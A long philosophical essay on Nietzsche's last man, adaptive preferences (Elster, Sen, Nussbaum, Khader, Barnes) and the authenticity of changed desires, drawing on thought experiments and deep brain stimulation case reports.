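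Another objection is that Zarathustra's contempt is elitist, and it is hard to deny that Nietzsche was. Hurka attributes to him a "maximax" view, that the aim is to raise the best individuals as high as possible, however the rest fare. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* denies that Nietzsche set this goal for everyone. But Araldi (2026), in the preprint *Nietzsche, o Humano, demasiado Humano e o Super-Humano*, quotes an 1883 note in which Nietzsche contrasts the levelling of humanity, which produces the last man, with his own movement, which would abandon equality and create the "super-powerful". The political philosopher Lawrence Hatab, quoted in the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *Nihilism's Conscience*, says Nietzsche feared democracy would lead to the last man's "happy nihilism". Hatab concedes that he is, in significant ways, reading Nietzsche against Nietzsche.

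The argument about contentment does not depend on this elitism. If the last men lack something valuable, they all lack it, and an egalitarian can regret that for everyone's sake. The contempt is more harmful when critics extend it to actual people. Katsafanas suggests picturing an easygoing man who watches television, chats with friends and clocks in at work. But friendship appears on most lists of objective goods, and this man may care about his friends a great deal.

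People with highest values can also be dangerous. Katsafanas contrasts the last man with the fanatic, who protects his highest value by refusing to question it. Thomas More, whom many people admire for dying for his conscience, had six people burned at the stake, which the last man would not do. Oyarzún-Montes likewise asks why a small, safe life should count as the great danger when people pursuing distant ideals have excused terrible crimes. He answers that the last men's world keeps changing. Nietzsche was writing in the age of railways and the telegraph, when machines were already speeding up social change. People who have given up on wanting anything different can only adapt to these changes, and have no say in where they lead. This is a better objection to the last men than that they are dull, because it describes a society whose values will keep drifting while its members believe they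 have already reached their goal.

Finally, one might object that nobody in the last men's world is worse off, since even the most likely victims, the people in the asylum, went there voluntarily. But a potential Goethe born among the last men would probably never write a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004) explains that Nietzsche attacked morality partly because he thought it harmed the flourishing of such people, the highest types. The people in the market place also have something to lose, since Zarathustra tells them that they still have in them the "chaos" needed to create. If the change took many generations, though, perhaps no single person would lose anything. It would be like the death of a language whose last speakers were happy to give it up. Many people would still call that a loss, but those who think that nothing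 can be bad unless it is bad for somebody would have to disagree.

### Huxley's citizens and Nozick's machine

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) also describes a contented society, and readers often mention its citizens alongside the last men. But Huxley's World State grows its citizens in bottles, deprives lower-caste embryos of oxygen, trains children in their sleep and gives a drug called soma to adults who feel low. A reader can object to these methods without deciding whether the resulting lives are good. Nobody did anything similar to the last men, whom Zarathustra describes as having "No shepherd and one herd". Adaptive preferences form when people stop wanting what poverty or oppression has put out of reach. The last men's preferences are not adaptive in this sense, because nobody is keeping greatness from them.

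In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe that she was writing a great novel. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. Their refusal is a problem for hedonists, but preference theorists can explain it easily, since the woman in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one. The last man is a harder case for preference theorists. He correctly believes that he is warm and well fed, and he gets what he wants because he wants so little.

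### For and against technology

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the figure famous again in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, because it satisfied people's desire to be recognized as equals better than any rival. But he worried that citizens with nothing left to fight for would become last men, or would find this so intolerable that they would fight for the sake of fighting. He hoped that business, politics and dangerous sports would give ambitious people an outlet for their ambition.

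In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama suggested that Prozac gave confidence to women who lacked it, that Ritalin calmed boys who would not sit still, and that together they nudged both sexes towards the same self-satisfied and compliant personality. This is speculative, but it shows how technology could produce last men without a World State to plan it, because each patient would have a good reason to take the pills.

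In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) uses the last man to make the opposite case. He names the last man as an enemy, quotes much of Zarathustra's speech, and lists Nietzsche among the movement's patron saints. Andreessen sees the danger as stagnation, which he blames on regulation, central planning and excessive caution. He argues that building technology takes ambition and courage, and he wants people to deliberately become the kind who can do it.

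Andreessen's quotation conveniently leaves out the lines in which the last men abandon harsh regions because they need warmth, and those about their little pleasures and their regard for health. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he praises energy for giving people "light, safety, and warmth" and promises to make everything cheap and abundant. He does not expect abundance to make anyone complacent, because he thinks human wants are infinite. But the last man is someone whose wants have run out. If people can become like him, the manifesto's programme could produce the enemy Andreessen warns against. According to an essay in City Journal, Nietzsche would almost certainly have rejected techno-optimism anyway, as a secular version of Christianity in which engineers build the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth.

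Transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limitations through technology, have argued about whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of their movement. In 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the resemblance superficial. He argued that Nietzsche hoped for personal growth and cultural refinement in a few exceptional individuals, not technological change, whereas transhumanists care about everyone's welfare and so have at least as much in common with Mill. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner replied in 2009 that the similarities were fundamental, because Nietzsche and the transhumanists both see human nature as changeable and capable of further development. Nietzsche relied mainly on education to bring this about, but Sorgner argues that educating children and altering their genes are structurally similar, so a Nietzschean need not rule out genetic enhancement.

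Sorgner seems right that Nietzsche's ideas do not exclude technology as a means, but what people would use it for matters more. *Last Man or Overman?* (Zimmerman, 2011) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that engineers will give people greatly enhanced capacities and dramatically longer lives. Enhanced capacities could help people do something difficult. But the last men already have long lives, which Zarathustra mentions as a criticism.

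Araldi thinks that Nietzsche's overman is incompatible with current ideas of the posthuman, and that the hope of finding immortality and happiness through science is all too human. He suggests, with some irony, that AI and algorithms might protect people from the worst kind of despair but take away their self-respect and their ability to criticise themselves. But he also argues that Nietzsche never worked out how anyone could become an overman, and eventually gave up the project. This makes it hard to say which enhancements, if any, Nietzsche should have welcomed. A drug that made people more dissatisfied with themselves might be closer to what Zarathustra was asking for, though the crowd in the market place would not have wanted it.

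## Preferences adapted to limited options

People often stop wanting something because they cannot have it. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox who can't reach the ripe grapes on a high vine declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference.

The fable does not quite fit adaptive preferences. As the philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the fox comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour. A fox with a purely adaptive preference would know that the grapes were sweet but no longer want them.

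### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's preferences. On their view, shutting the fox out of the vineyard costs him nothing, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects to be shut out, as Elster objects in the chapter *Sour grapes*, so his opinion can hardly justify doing it. Holton distinguishes two complaints here. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them in the end, and the theory would recommend nothing in particular. And the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. The second complaint is more pressing, since nobody adapts to everything. (Toothache has few admirers.)

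Elster sees nothing wrong with deliberately fitting one's wants to one's circumstances, which he calls character planning. A Buddhist, for example, may train herself to stop craving what she can't have because she wants to be a person without such cravings. The fox's preference, by contrast, changed without his planning or noticing it.

Elster expected that people who adapt their preferences without realizing it would tend to overshoot, giving up more than they need to, and would think less of what they can't have. People who plan the change could stop at the right point, and would usually learn to think better of what they do have. Mongin (1991) notes that nobody has tested this, and that the two processes often mix. Suppose a soldier asks to be sent to the front, partly hoping that battle will make him brave, and becomes recklessly indifferent to danger. He has overshot, but he both planned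 the change and adapted to his surroundings, so his case doesn't count for or against Elster's prediction.

The difference between adaptation and character planning is hard to define. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book, and each misjudges some cases. Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planners are subject to the laws of nature, so their preferences have causes too. He also contrasts unconscious with conscious change, but people get hungry without deciding to, and that doesn't make their desire for food suspect. Finally, Elster suggests that a mere drive shapes the fox's preference, whereas a preference about preferences shapes the planner's. Colburn answers with an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife raised to obey hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't. If that wish gradually overcomes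 her dislike, she counts as planning her character on this account, though she may value obedience only because her society offers independent women so little.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptation has a covert explanation, one that would stop being the explanation if the person knew about it. He compares it to a cinema flashing single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience leave wanting ice cream and think they want it for its virtues. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. The Buddhist's change has no covert explanation, because she knows why she has stopped wanting things. Hunger doesn't have one either, because someone who realises that she is hungry from skipping lunch stays just as hungry.

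Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences that form covertly. This reply has some appeal. A man may have fallen for his wife because she reminded him of a schoolteacher, and might have been put off if he had realised it, but his love is not obviously defective. Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the resulting preferences and argues that only character planning makes them coherent. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general, which seems to conflict with his scorn for these ones.

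### Elster's tests

Elster also looked for signs of autonomy that an observer could check without knowing how a preference arose. One sign is that the person still ranks something she can't have above the best thing she can. A clerk who would rather be an astronaut has evidently not trimmed all her wants to fit her prospects. The other test, which Elster put forward more tentatively, compares a person's rankings when different options are open to her. Let P₁ stand for "strictly preferred" under one set of options and P₂ for the same under another. Then there should be no x and y such that

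x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

She may become indifferent between two things when her options change, but she may not reverse her ranking of them.

Failing the first test creates only a presumption that a preference is adaptive. A woman who already lives in the village she loves best fails it, even though her preference is not an adaptation. The second test wrongly counts against people whose preferences change because they learn. Mongin asks whether a farmer who returns to the countryside after working in the city is addicted to the old life or better informed about both. If he once preferred the city and changed his mind by living there, the change is to his credit.

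The tests can also conflict, as Mongin shows with Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose industrial workers came to imagine a fairer industrial society and preferred it to the one they had. They pass the first test but fail the second, because the comparison also lowered their opinion of the society they had and so reversed their ranking of it against the pre-industrial world. Mongin adds that the second test requires assuming that people before the Industrial Revolution already had a view about a society they could not have foreseen.

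### Contentment as evidence

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with how adaptation hides deprivation than with autonomy. He argued that people who live in hardship for years with no hope of change learn to take pleasure in "small mercies", so a government that measures only their satisfaction will conclude that they need little. He often cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only about one widow in forty did, though widows were among the most deprived people in rural India.

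The widows were describing their health, not their preferences. They may have wanted to be well as much as anyone but expected less. But if people lower their standard for "healthy", they probably lower it for "satisfied" too.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) applied the argument to women in poor countries. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and with no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concludes that a just society must be judged by what people are actually able to do and be, for example whether they can stay healthy and move about freely. She still consults desires, but as a check on her list of these capabilities. People who have gained such capabilities rarely want to give them up, which supports the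 list.

Serene Khader, another philosopher, thinks this picture can be unfair to the people it is meant to help. She counts a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and would not be expected to form in good ones. By this definition, a woman who eats last and least so that her husband and sons can have more has an adaptive preference, but she may have made a shrewd bargain, since she depends on her family's goodwill. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader means to place the fault in the failure to flourish and to treat oppressed people as making reasonable choices among poor options. An aid worker can then accept the woman's account of her reasons and still think she should eat more.

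This seems fairer than treating her as a dupe, though it needs an account of basic flourishing that the woman herself could accept. Having enough food is an easy case. Critics often complain that calling a preference adaptive is disrespectful in itself. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to avoid this objection while keeping the concept as a tool for criticising injustice.

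### In defence of adaptation

Bruckner has also defended adaptive preferences more generally. He argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal identifies which ones. Someone who wanted to be a concert violinist, injured her hand and came to love teaching has adapted to a closed option. If she is glad, on reflection, to love teaching, it is hard to see what is wrong with her preference. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring (2018)* goes further and argues that philosophers have been wrong to focus on adaptation at all. However, the woman who eats last may also meet Bruckner's criterion, because she may approve of her preference, particularly if everyone she respects has praised her for it.

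The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to how people use the idea of adapted preferences against disabled people. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and outsiders who find this hard to believe can reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes holds that a physical disability makes someone different from most people but does not, by itself, make her worse off. She argues that the reply would cast doubt on anyone's contentment, since every kind of life closes some options, yet nobody discounts a man's contentment because he can't bear children. In her view, people single out disabled people's contentment for suspicion because they already assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* similarly warns against defining disability in a way that assumes it lowers welfare.

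Barnes's argument is a good defence of disabled people who say that they value their lives, but it gives less support to the comparative claim that they are no worse off than they would have been without their disabilities. A woman blind from birth can't compare blindness with sight from experience, and neither can the sighted neighbour who pities her. Barnes's argument is also about physical disability, and some philosophers who accept it deny that it extends to intellectual disability.

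In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) distinguishes between whether a preference might be a poor guide to a person's own interests and whether it might be a poor guide to just policy. A wheelchair user who has come to enjoy staying at home may be right that her life is good, but it doesn't follow that the town hall needs no ramp. David Enoch holds that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has shaped them. He also suggests that they may rest on the wrong kind of reason. For example, being unable to reach some grapes gives a person a reason to wish she didn't want them, but it doesn't make the grapes taste worse.

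### The woman in the small room

Suppose an illness confines a woman called Vera to a small sealed room because ordinary air would kill her. She longs to go outside. Then she takes a drug with no side effects, and soon she likes the room so much that she would rather stay than go out.

The details can vary. Vera may have chosen the drug, or a nurse may have slipped it into her tea. There may have been no safe way out, or the hospital may have had a cheap mask that would have let her walk in the park. Someone may also be making money from her stay.

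| Account | Does it matter whether she chose the drug? | Does it matter whether anyone could have opened the door? | Does it matter who profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Yes | Only through what she believed about it | No |
| Colburn | Yes, on a generous reading | No | No |
| Sen and Nussbaum | No, she still can't go out | Not to her deprivation, but to who is at fault | No |
| Khader | No | Yes, to what others should do | No |
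| Bruckner | Only if it affects her own appraisal | Only if it affects her own appraisal | Only if it affects her own appraisal |
| Enoch | Yes, if the secret dose was an injustice | Yes, if keeping it shut was an injustice | Only if profit led to the injustice |
| Barnes | No, the drug is a reason for doubt either way | No | No |

If Vera chose to take the drug, Elster should regard her as planning her character. But she still fails his test against reversals, because she preferred the park when she could go there and prefers the room now that she can't. This is another case where the test gives the wrong result. If the nurse drugged her, the change did not originate in Vera, which was Elster's objection in the case of the fox.

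The secret dose is a problem for Colburn's account. The chosen drug is not, because he allows that someone may knowingly choose a treatment that works by covert means. But in his strict sense, an explanation is covert only if it has to be hidden, and a chemical can work just as well on a patient who knows about it. The explanation of Vera's preference was hidden from her but did not have to be, so it was not covert. Colburn could reply that deciding for oneself requires more than freedom from covert influence, and that the nurse violated another requirement, but he would then have to say which one.

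If a woman lived in the room without the drug and said she was happy there, Barnes would believe her unless there was an independent reason not to. The drug is such a reason in Vera's case, because it would have made her just as fond of a coal cellar. Her liking the room is therefore weak evidence of how good it is, whether or not she chose to take the drug.

The mask matters most to Enoch and Khader. If nothing could have let Vera out, liking the room deprives her of nothing, and taking the drug seems sensible. Once a mask exists, her new preference may keep her indoors for life, and Khader would want someone to talk to her about leaving. If withholding the mask was unjust, Enoch should find that her preference lacks autonomy, even though she chose the drug. Begon's distinction also applies, since Vera may be right that she is happy even though the hospital still owes her a mask. Elster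 can fault her only if she never asked about one. He opens his chapter with the prayer of Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, the courage to change what one can, and the wisdom to know the difference. The drug gave Vera serenity, but that did not replace courage or wisdom.

Profit alone never changes how we should judge her preference, because a company can make money from a drug that a patient was wise to take. But if the hospital charges by the day, that may be why nobody mentioned the mask.

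### The last man's open door

Now suppose that Vera was healthy, the door was open, and the nurse drugged her anyway. Her options were not limited, so her liking for the room is not an adaptive preference, yet it is at least as troubling as before. This counts in favour of the view that adaptation is not what makes such preferences troubling.

The last man also has other options, so on Elster's account his preferences are not adaptive either. He could climb a mountain or write a tragedy, but he no longer wishes to. His preferences do not meet Khader's conditions either, since he has food, health and company, and writing tragedies is not necessary for basic flourishing. Nussbaum could say that he has most of the capabilities on her list and leaves some unused.

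His grandchildren are a harder case. Once nobody wants tragedies, the theatres close and nobody is left who can teach the craft. A child who might have become a playwright grows up without that as a real option, and learns to want what is available. Her preferences may well be adaptive, even though the people who removed the option did so only by losing interest in it.

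## Authenticity: whether a changed preference is the person's own

If a nurse drugs Vera's tea and the drug makes her fond of the small room, most people would say that the fondness is not really hers. They mean that it is not authentic, even though Vera is the one who feels it and acts on it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference authentic.

Whether a preference is a person's own affects how others judge and treat them. Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, observes that people praise singers for remaining true to themselves when they refuse cosmetic surgery. Many people would also give less weight to a patient's refusal of treatment if they doubted that it was authentic.

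### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person's attitude to her own desires is what matters. She has what he called a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which is more than wanting to have the desire. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that she can understand her patients. She doesn't want the craving to make her take the drug, so her wish to feel it is not a second-order volition.

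On this theory, a desire is a person's own if she wants to be moved by it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins anyway, he can call it "a force other than his own", Frankfurt's phrase as quoted on a Pomona College page. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins.

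On this theory, neither the strength of a desire nor its origin determines whether it is the person's own. If Mr. B. wanted to be moved by his taste for Johnny Cash, that taste was his own while the battery lasted.

One objection is that the theory leads to a regress. The addict's wish to be free of his craving is also a desire, so we can fairly ask whether that wish is his own. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end. Otherwise, Frankfurt has to explain why second-order desires settle which desires are a person's own. The philosopher Gary Watson pressed this point in 1975, arguing that higher-order desires are just more desires. Suppose a man from a strict family loves dancing and sees nothing wrong with it, but can't get rid of a wish that he had no urge to dance. That second-order wish seems less his own than his love of dancing.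 Watson thought it better to look at what a person values.

Frankfurt later replied that the regress of higher-order desires can stop once the person is wholehearted, meaning that she has no reservations about the desire and no wish to reconsider it. Similarly, someone who has checked a sum and is satisfied with the result does not need to check whether she checked it correctly. This reply deals with the regress reasonably well, but it is less help against the objection that somebody could implant the higher-order desires too. For example, a nurse could give Vera one pill that makes her like the room and another that makes her wholeheartedly glad that she likes it.

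Brain stimulation makes the objection less fanciful. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes an imaginary patient who consents to stimulation and, while the current is on, embraces her changed desires and asks for more. When the current is off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. If she is wholehearted both times, Frankfurt's theory implies that each set of desires is her own while it lasts. Frankfurt was willing to accept such results because he thought that circumstances beyond our control make us all what we are, and that it makes no difference if one of those circumstances is a manipulator.

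### Learning where a desire came from

Some accounts of authenticity add a condition about the desire's history. John Christman's version makes the person herself the judge. A desire is her own if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it, provided she can think clearly about this and nothing is distorting her judgement. In 1991 his test was whether she would have resisted the process if she had been paying attention to it. In later work he asked whether the history would make her feel alienated from the desire.

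If a friend went back over those twenty years of late nights with the junior lawyer who used to paint, she might be appalled at how they had changed her, and her devotion to the firm would then fail the test. But she might shrug and decide that her paintings were no great loss, in which case it would pass.

Christman's test also handles the drugged tea, which was a problem for Colburn. The result depends on how Vera would react if she learned about the drug. If she would be furious and reject her fondness for the room, that fondness was never her own.

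The test can also be too strict. A man who loves opera may be mortified to learn that his love began with an aria in an airline advertisement. Yet he has since spent thirty years listening to Verdi, and it is doubtful that his embarrassment means the love is not his own. A more serious difficulty is that a thorough manipulator would also make the victim approve of the manipulation.

On internalist theories like Frankfurt's, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how her attitudes fit together, while on externalist theories it also depends on the desire's history. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* explains that, on an internalist view, stimulation might even increase a patient's autonomy by strengthening a desire that she endorses but that had been too weak to move her. The unintended effects of stimulation are more of a threat to autonomy on an externalist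 view.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument for taking history into account. In it, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has thought carefully about her life and values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants more publications. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, wholeheartedly endorses her new values.

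Since the two women now have the same values and the same attitudes to them, a theory based only on the present must treat them alike. Mele thinks this is a mistake, because only Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to weigh a new value against those she already had. She also can't get rid of the new values, and she didn't arrange the brainwashing. If she had hired the brainwashers to cure her of laziness, Mele's verdict could be different.

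Beth's case also shows how Mele differs from Christman. If she learns what the dean did, she may be outraged, or she may thank him, since nothing now matters more to her than philosophy. If she thanks him, Christman could accept this as proof that the values are hers, or he could reply that the brainwashing has spoiled her judgement. But there is nothing wrong with her reasoning, so he could only object to where her values came from, as Mele does.

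Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, argues that a brainwashed person is still acting. She has beliefs and desires and makes plans, and if she isn't the one acting, it is hard to say who is. Richter agrees that we would not hold her morally responsible for wrongs she was brainwashed into committing. So Beth's articles are her own work, even if the ambition behind them is not her own.

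The most common reply to Mele is that everyone's first values came from outside. Ann may love work because her parents praised her only when she brought home good marks, long before she could have an opinion about it. If Beth's values are not her own because other people put them there, Ann's are not hers either.

Mele answers that a small child has few capacities to bypass and no settled values to destroy, whereas Beth had both. This seems right as far as it goes, but it does not easily account for a child whose parents raise her so that she can never question their beliefs. Her parents may have bypassed nothing, because the capacities never developed, yet her values seem less her own than Ann's. A better answer is that an ordinary upbringing leaves a person able to examine her values later and drop some of them, as Ann could have done for years.

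But this answer also gives Beth a way to make the new values her own. Suppose the brainwashing wears off enough for her to question it. Over the next twenty years she argues about her work with friends, nearly resigns twice, finds out about the dean and decides to stay. By then her love of philosophy seems to be hers rather than his. It doesn't become hers on any particular day, so authenticity must be a matter of degree.

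Some of the feeling that Beth's values are not her own may be anger at the dean. We can check this by removing him from the story. Bailey (2023), in *What must be lost*, mentions that brain tumours have dramatically changed people's emotional reactions. If a tumour had given Beth her new values overnight, nobody would have wronged her, but her friends would probably still doubt that this was really Beth. So history seems to matter to authenticity even when nobody is to blame for it.

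### A given self or a chosen one

Some people voluntarily ask their doctors for a new personality. In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described shy and tentative patients who became confident on Prozac and asked to stay on it after their original symptoms had gone. Erler cautions that it is hard to tell whether the drug improved on their normal selves or cured a long depression. Still, Kramer's patients became central to a debate about enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve people who are not ill.

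The bioethicist Carl Elliott described the worry that such changes affect a person's identity, and that a new personality or even a new face would "cut much closer to the bone" than ordinary improvement. He does not seem to endorse it fully. The worry rests on the idea that a person has a given self, which she can discover and be true to, or betray. A shy woman who takes a pill to become outgoing may be happier, but on this view she risks living somebody else's life.

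David DeGrazia, another bioethicist, thinks of authenticity as self-creation, and holds that a project of changing oneself is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, explain what he means by autonomous. The person must choose the project because she prefers it, and she must identify with this preference and want to have it. She must not identify with it mainly because of influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection, a requirement much like Christman's. The shy woman can meet these conditions, but she would fail if she realised that she wanted to be outgoing only because her employer likes bubbly receptionists, and resented it.

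Erler and the psychiatrist Tony Hope object that the idea of self-creation doesn't help a person work out what she really wants. If she is wondering whether her wish to be thin is her own or comes from her illness, it does little good to tell her that whatever she decides after careful reflection will be authentic, because she needs to know which of her thoughts to trust while reflecting. This is a more practical form of the regress that troubled Frankfurt.

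Pugh and colleagues respond that she should look at her values over time. They follow Laura Waddell Ekstrom in taking the true self to consist of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. Such values last because the person has good reasons for them, and she can defend them and feel comfortable owning them. A woman with anorexia could therefore consider her desires with and without stimulation, over many months, and see which fit with the rest of what she cares about. This is sensible advice, though it favours whatever a person has valued for longest. A religious convert, for example, would have to wait some time before her faith counted as her own. The test would also count Beth's implanted values as her own, because the dean's brainwashers left her with no competing values.

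Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill deny that a trait is part of a person's real self just because it fits her past. Continuing to have compulsions might suit the life story of someone who has had them for decades, but that hardly makes them part of who she really is. Pugh and colleagues reply that a person can regard large parts of her own history as bad, so a theory based on her values over time need not count her illness as authentic.

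It may be a mistake to choose between the given self and the chosen one. The bioethicist Erik Parens argues that critics of enhancement tend to be moved by gratitude for what we are given and enthusiasts by a wish to create, but that most people recognise both attitudes in themselves. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Pugh and colleagues quote, explains why both are reasonable. People have talents and dispositions that suit them to some lives better than others, and a person who ignores hers will probably be miserable. But these traits are not a fixed essence, and people sometimes change profoundly, though the change is difficult and never complete. Levy adds that someone who believes in a given self need not oppose drastic change. *A Christmas Carol* can be read as the story of a man who discovers that his miserliness was never part of his true self.

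The people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in *Becoming more oneself?* wanted to know whether brain stimulation had made them more or less themselves. Some changes felt alien to them, while others felt like a return to who they were. Liking a change was not enough to answer the question, since a person can come closer to her ideal self without becoming more herself.

### The patient who had to choose

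In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Three years after the operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent. When they adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms, so he had to choose between being manic but able to move and being clear-headed but bedridden.

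The patient could go to a nursing home, clear-headed but unable to leave his bed, or to a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. The doctors considered him competent without stimulation, and in that state he chose the ward. They then had him committed to it.

His preference for returning to stimulation, as distinct from the desires he would have once he was manic, looks authentic on every theory. Nothing suggests that he had reservations about it, which meets Frankfurt's condition. He knew that it came from his disease and three years' experience of the device, and he evidently did not reject it on that account, which meets Christman's. Nobody bypassed his judgement while he was making the choice. Being bedridden may have put him under terrible pressure, but people facing amputation are also under pressure, and we don't usually conclude that their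 choices are not their own.

The manic desires are harder to judge. The patient chose stimulation, but he did not necessarily endorse the wish to spend money he didn't have. He resembles Frankfurt's psychologist, who was prepared to have a craving but did not want to act on it. Once he was manic, he may have embraced his grand schemes wholeheartedly, or he may have become a wanton who did not care which impulse won. Frankfurt's theory has different implications in these two cases, and we cannot tell from the case report which was true. Christman would presumably set aside the manic patient's approval, because his judgement was impaired. On Mele's theory, the desires of the first mania were not his own, since the current produced them without his agreement. But he arranged the return of the mania himself, knowing what it was like, which weakens Mele's objection to the later desires, though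 a man this ill might fail other conditions of autonomy.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic in that state and alienated without it. As Richter points out, this is speculation, because nobody has published the patient's own account of how either state felt. He may have chosen stimulation because he wanted to walk. Walter Glannon described the case as a paradox in which a man uses his autonomy to give it up. That description is fair and doesn't depend on guessing which state felt authentic to the patient.

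The idea of a given self is of little use here, because the patient's unstimulated state was not his original self. Parkinson's disease had been changing his brain for years. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, think the relevant question is whether a patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating, because divorce and bereavement also force people to revise their idea of who they are. But a manic patient may well feel liberated while spending all his savings.

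His doctors knew which state to consult him in, because he was competent in only one. But *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes an imaginary patient, Ruth, who is competent in both. She has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers a riskier operation to remove the tumour.

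Meier and D'Sa consider several ways to decide between her preferences. Her surgeons could follow the preference she has at the stimulator's usual setting, which reflects how she lives most of the time, though the setting may have to change later. They could follow her latest decision, as doctors normally do, but she might make it in a state she is rarely in. They could follow her earliest decision, but she would have had the least time to think about it. They could also offer different treatments until she picks the same one in both states, if such a treatment exists and she still has a real choice.

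The most promising idea is to write down Ruth's reasons with the stimulator on and with it off, and show her each set in the other state. But she must read them in one state or the other, so she never has a neutral point of view from which to compare them. Turning the stimulator off does not provide one, because after some years the device may have become part of who she is. Meier and D'Sa decline to rank these methods, since doing so would require a theory of authenticity. Surgeons who hoped to use authenticity to determine what Ruth really wants would therefore have to settle what authenticity is first.

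### Seeing the true self in what one approves of

The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe has written about Mark Pierpont, who promoted the "ex-gay" movement while still struggling with his own homosexual desires. One could describe the desire as his real self and his religion as suppressing it, or the faith as his real self and the desire as a temptation. In The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe suggests that people decide between these descriptions by asking what sort of life is worth living. The writer Noah Millman replied that the real Pierpont was the one in conflict, because both sides came from him.

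Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested Knobe's suggestion in three studies. In the first, observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second found the same pattern and showed that it depends on the observer's own moral values. Liberals, for instance, tend to assign a man's homosexual desire to his true self, while conservatives are more likely to assign his belief that homosexuality is wrong to it. The third found that observers favoured what they considered good whether it was a feeling or a belief, so the pattern can't be explained just by a view that one is more genuine than the other.

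People judge the true selves of others as favourably as their own, according to a reply in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, so vanity does not fully explain the belief that people are good deep down. This belief may also affect other judgements. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, use it to explain why people's moral views influence what they think about someone's happiness or weakness of will.

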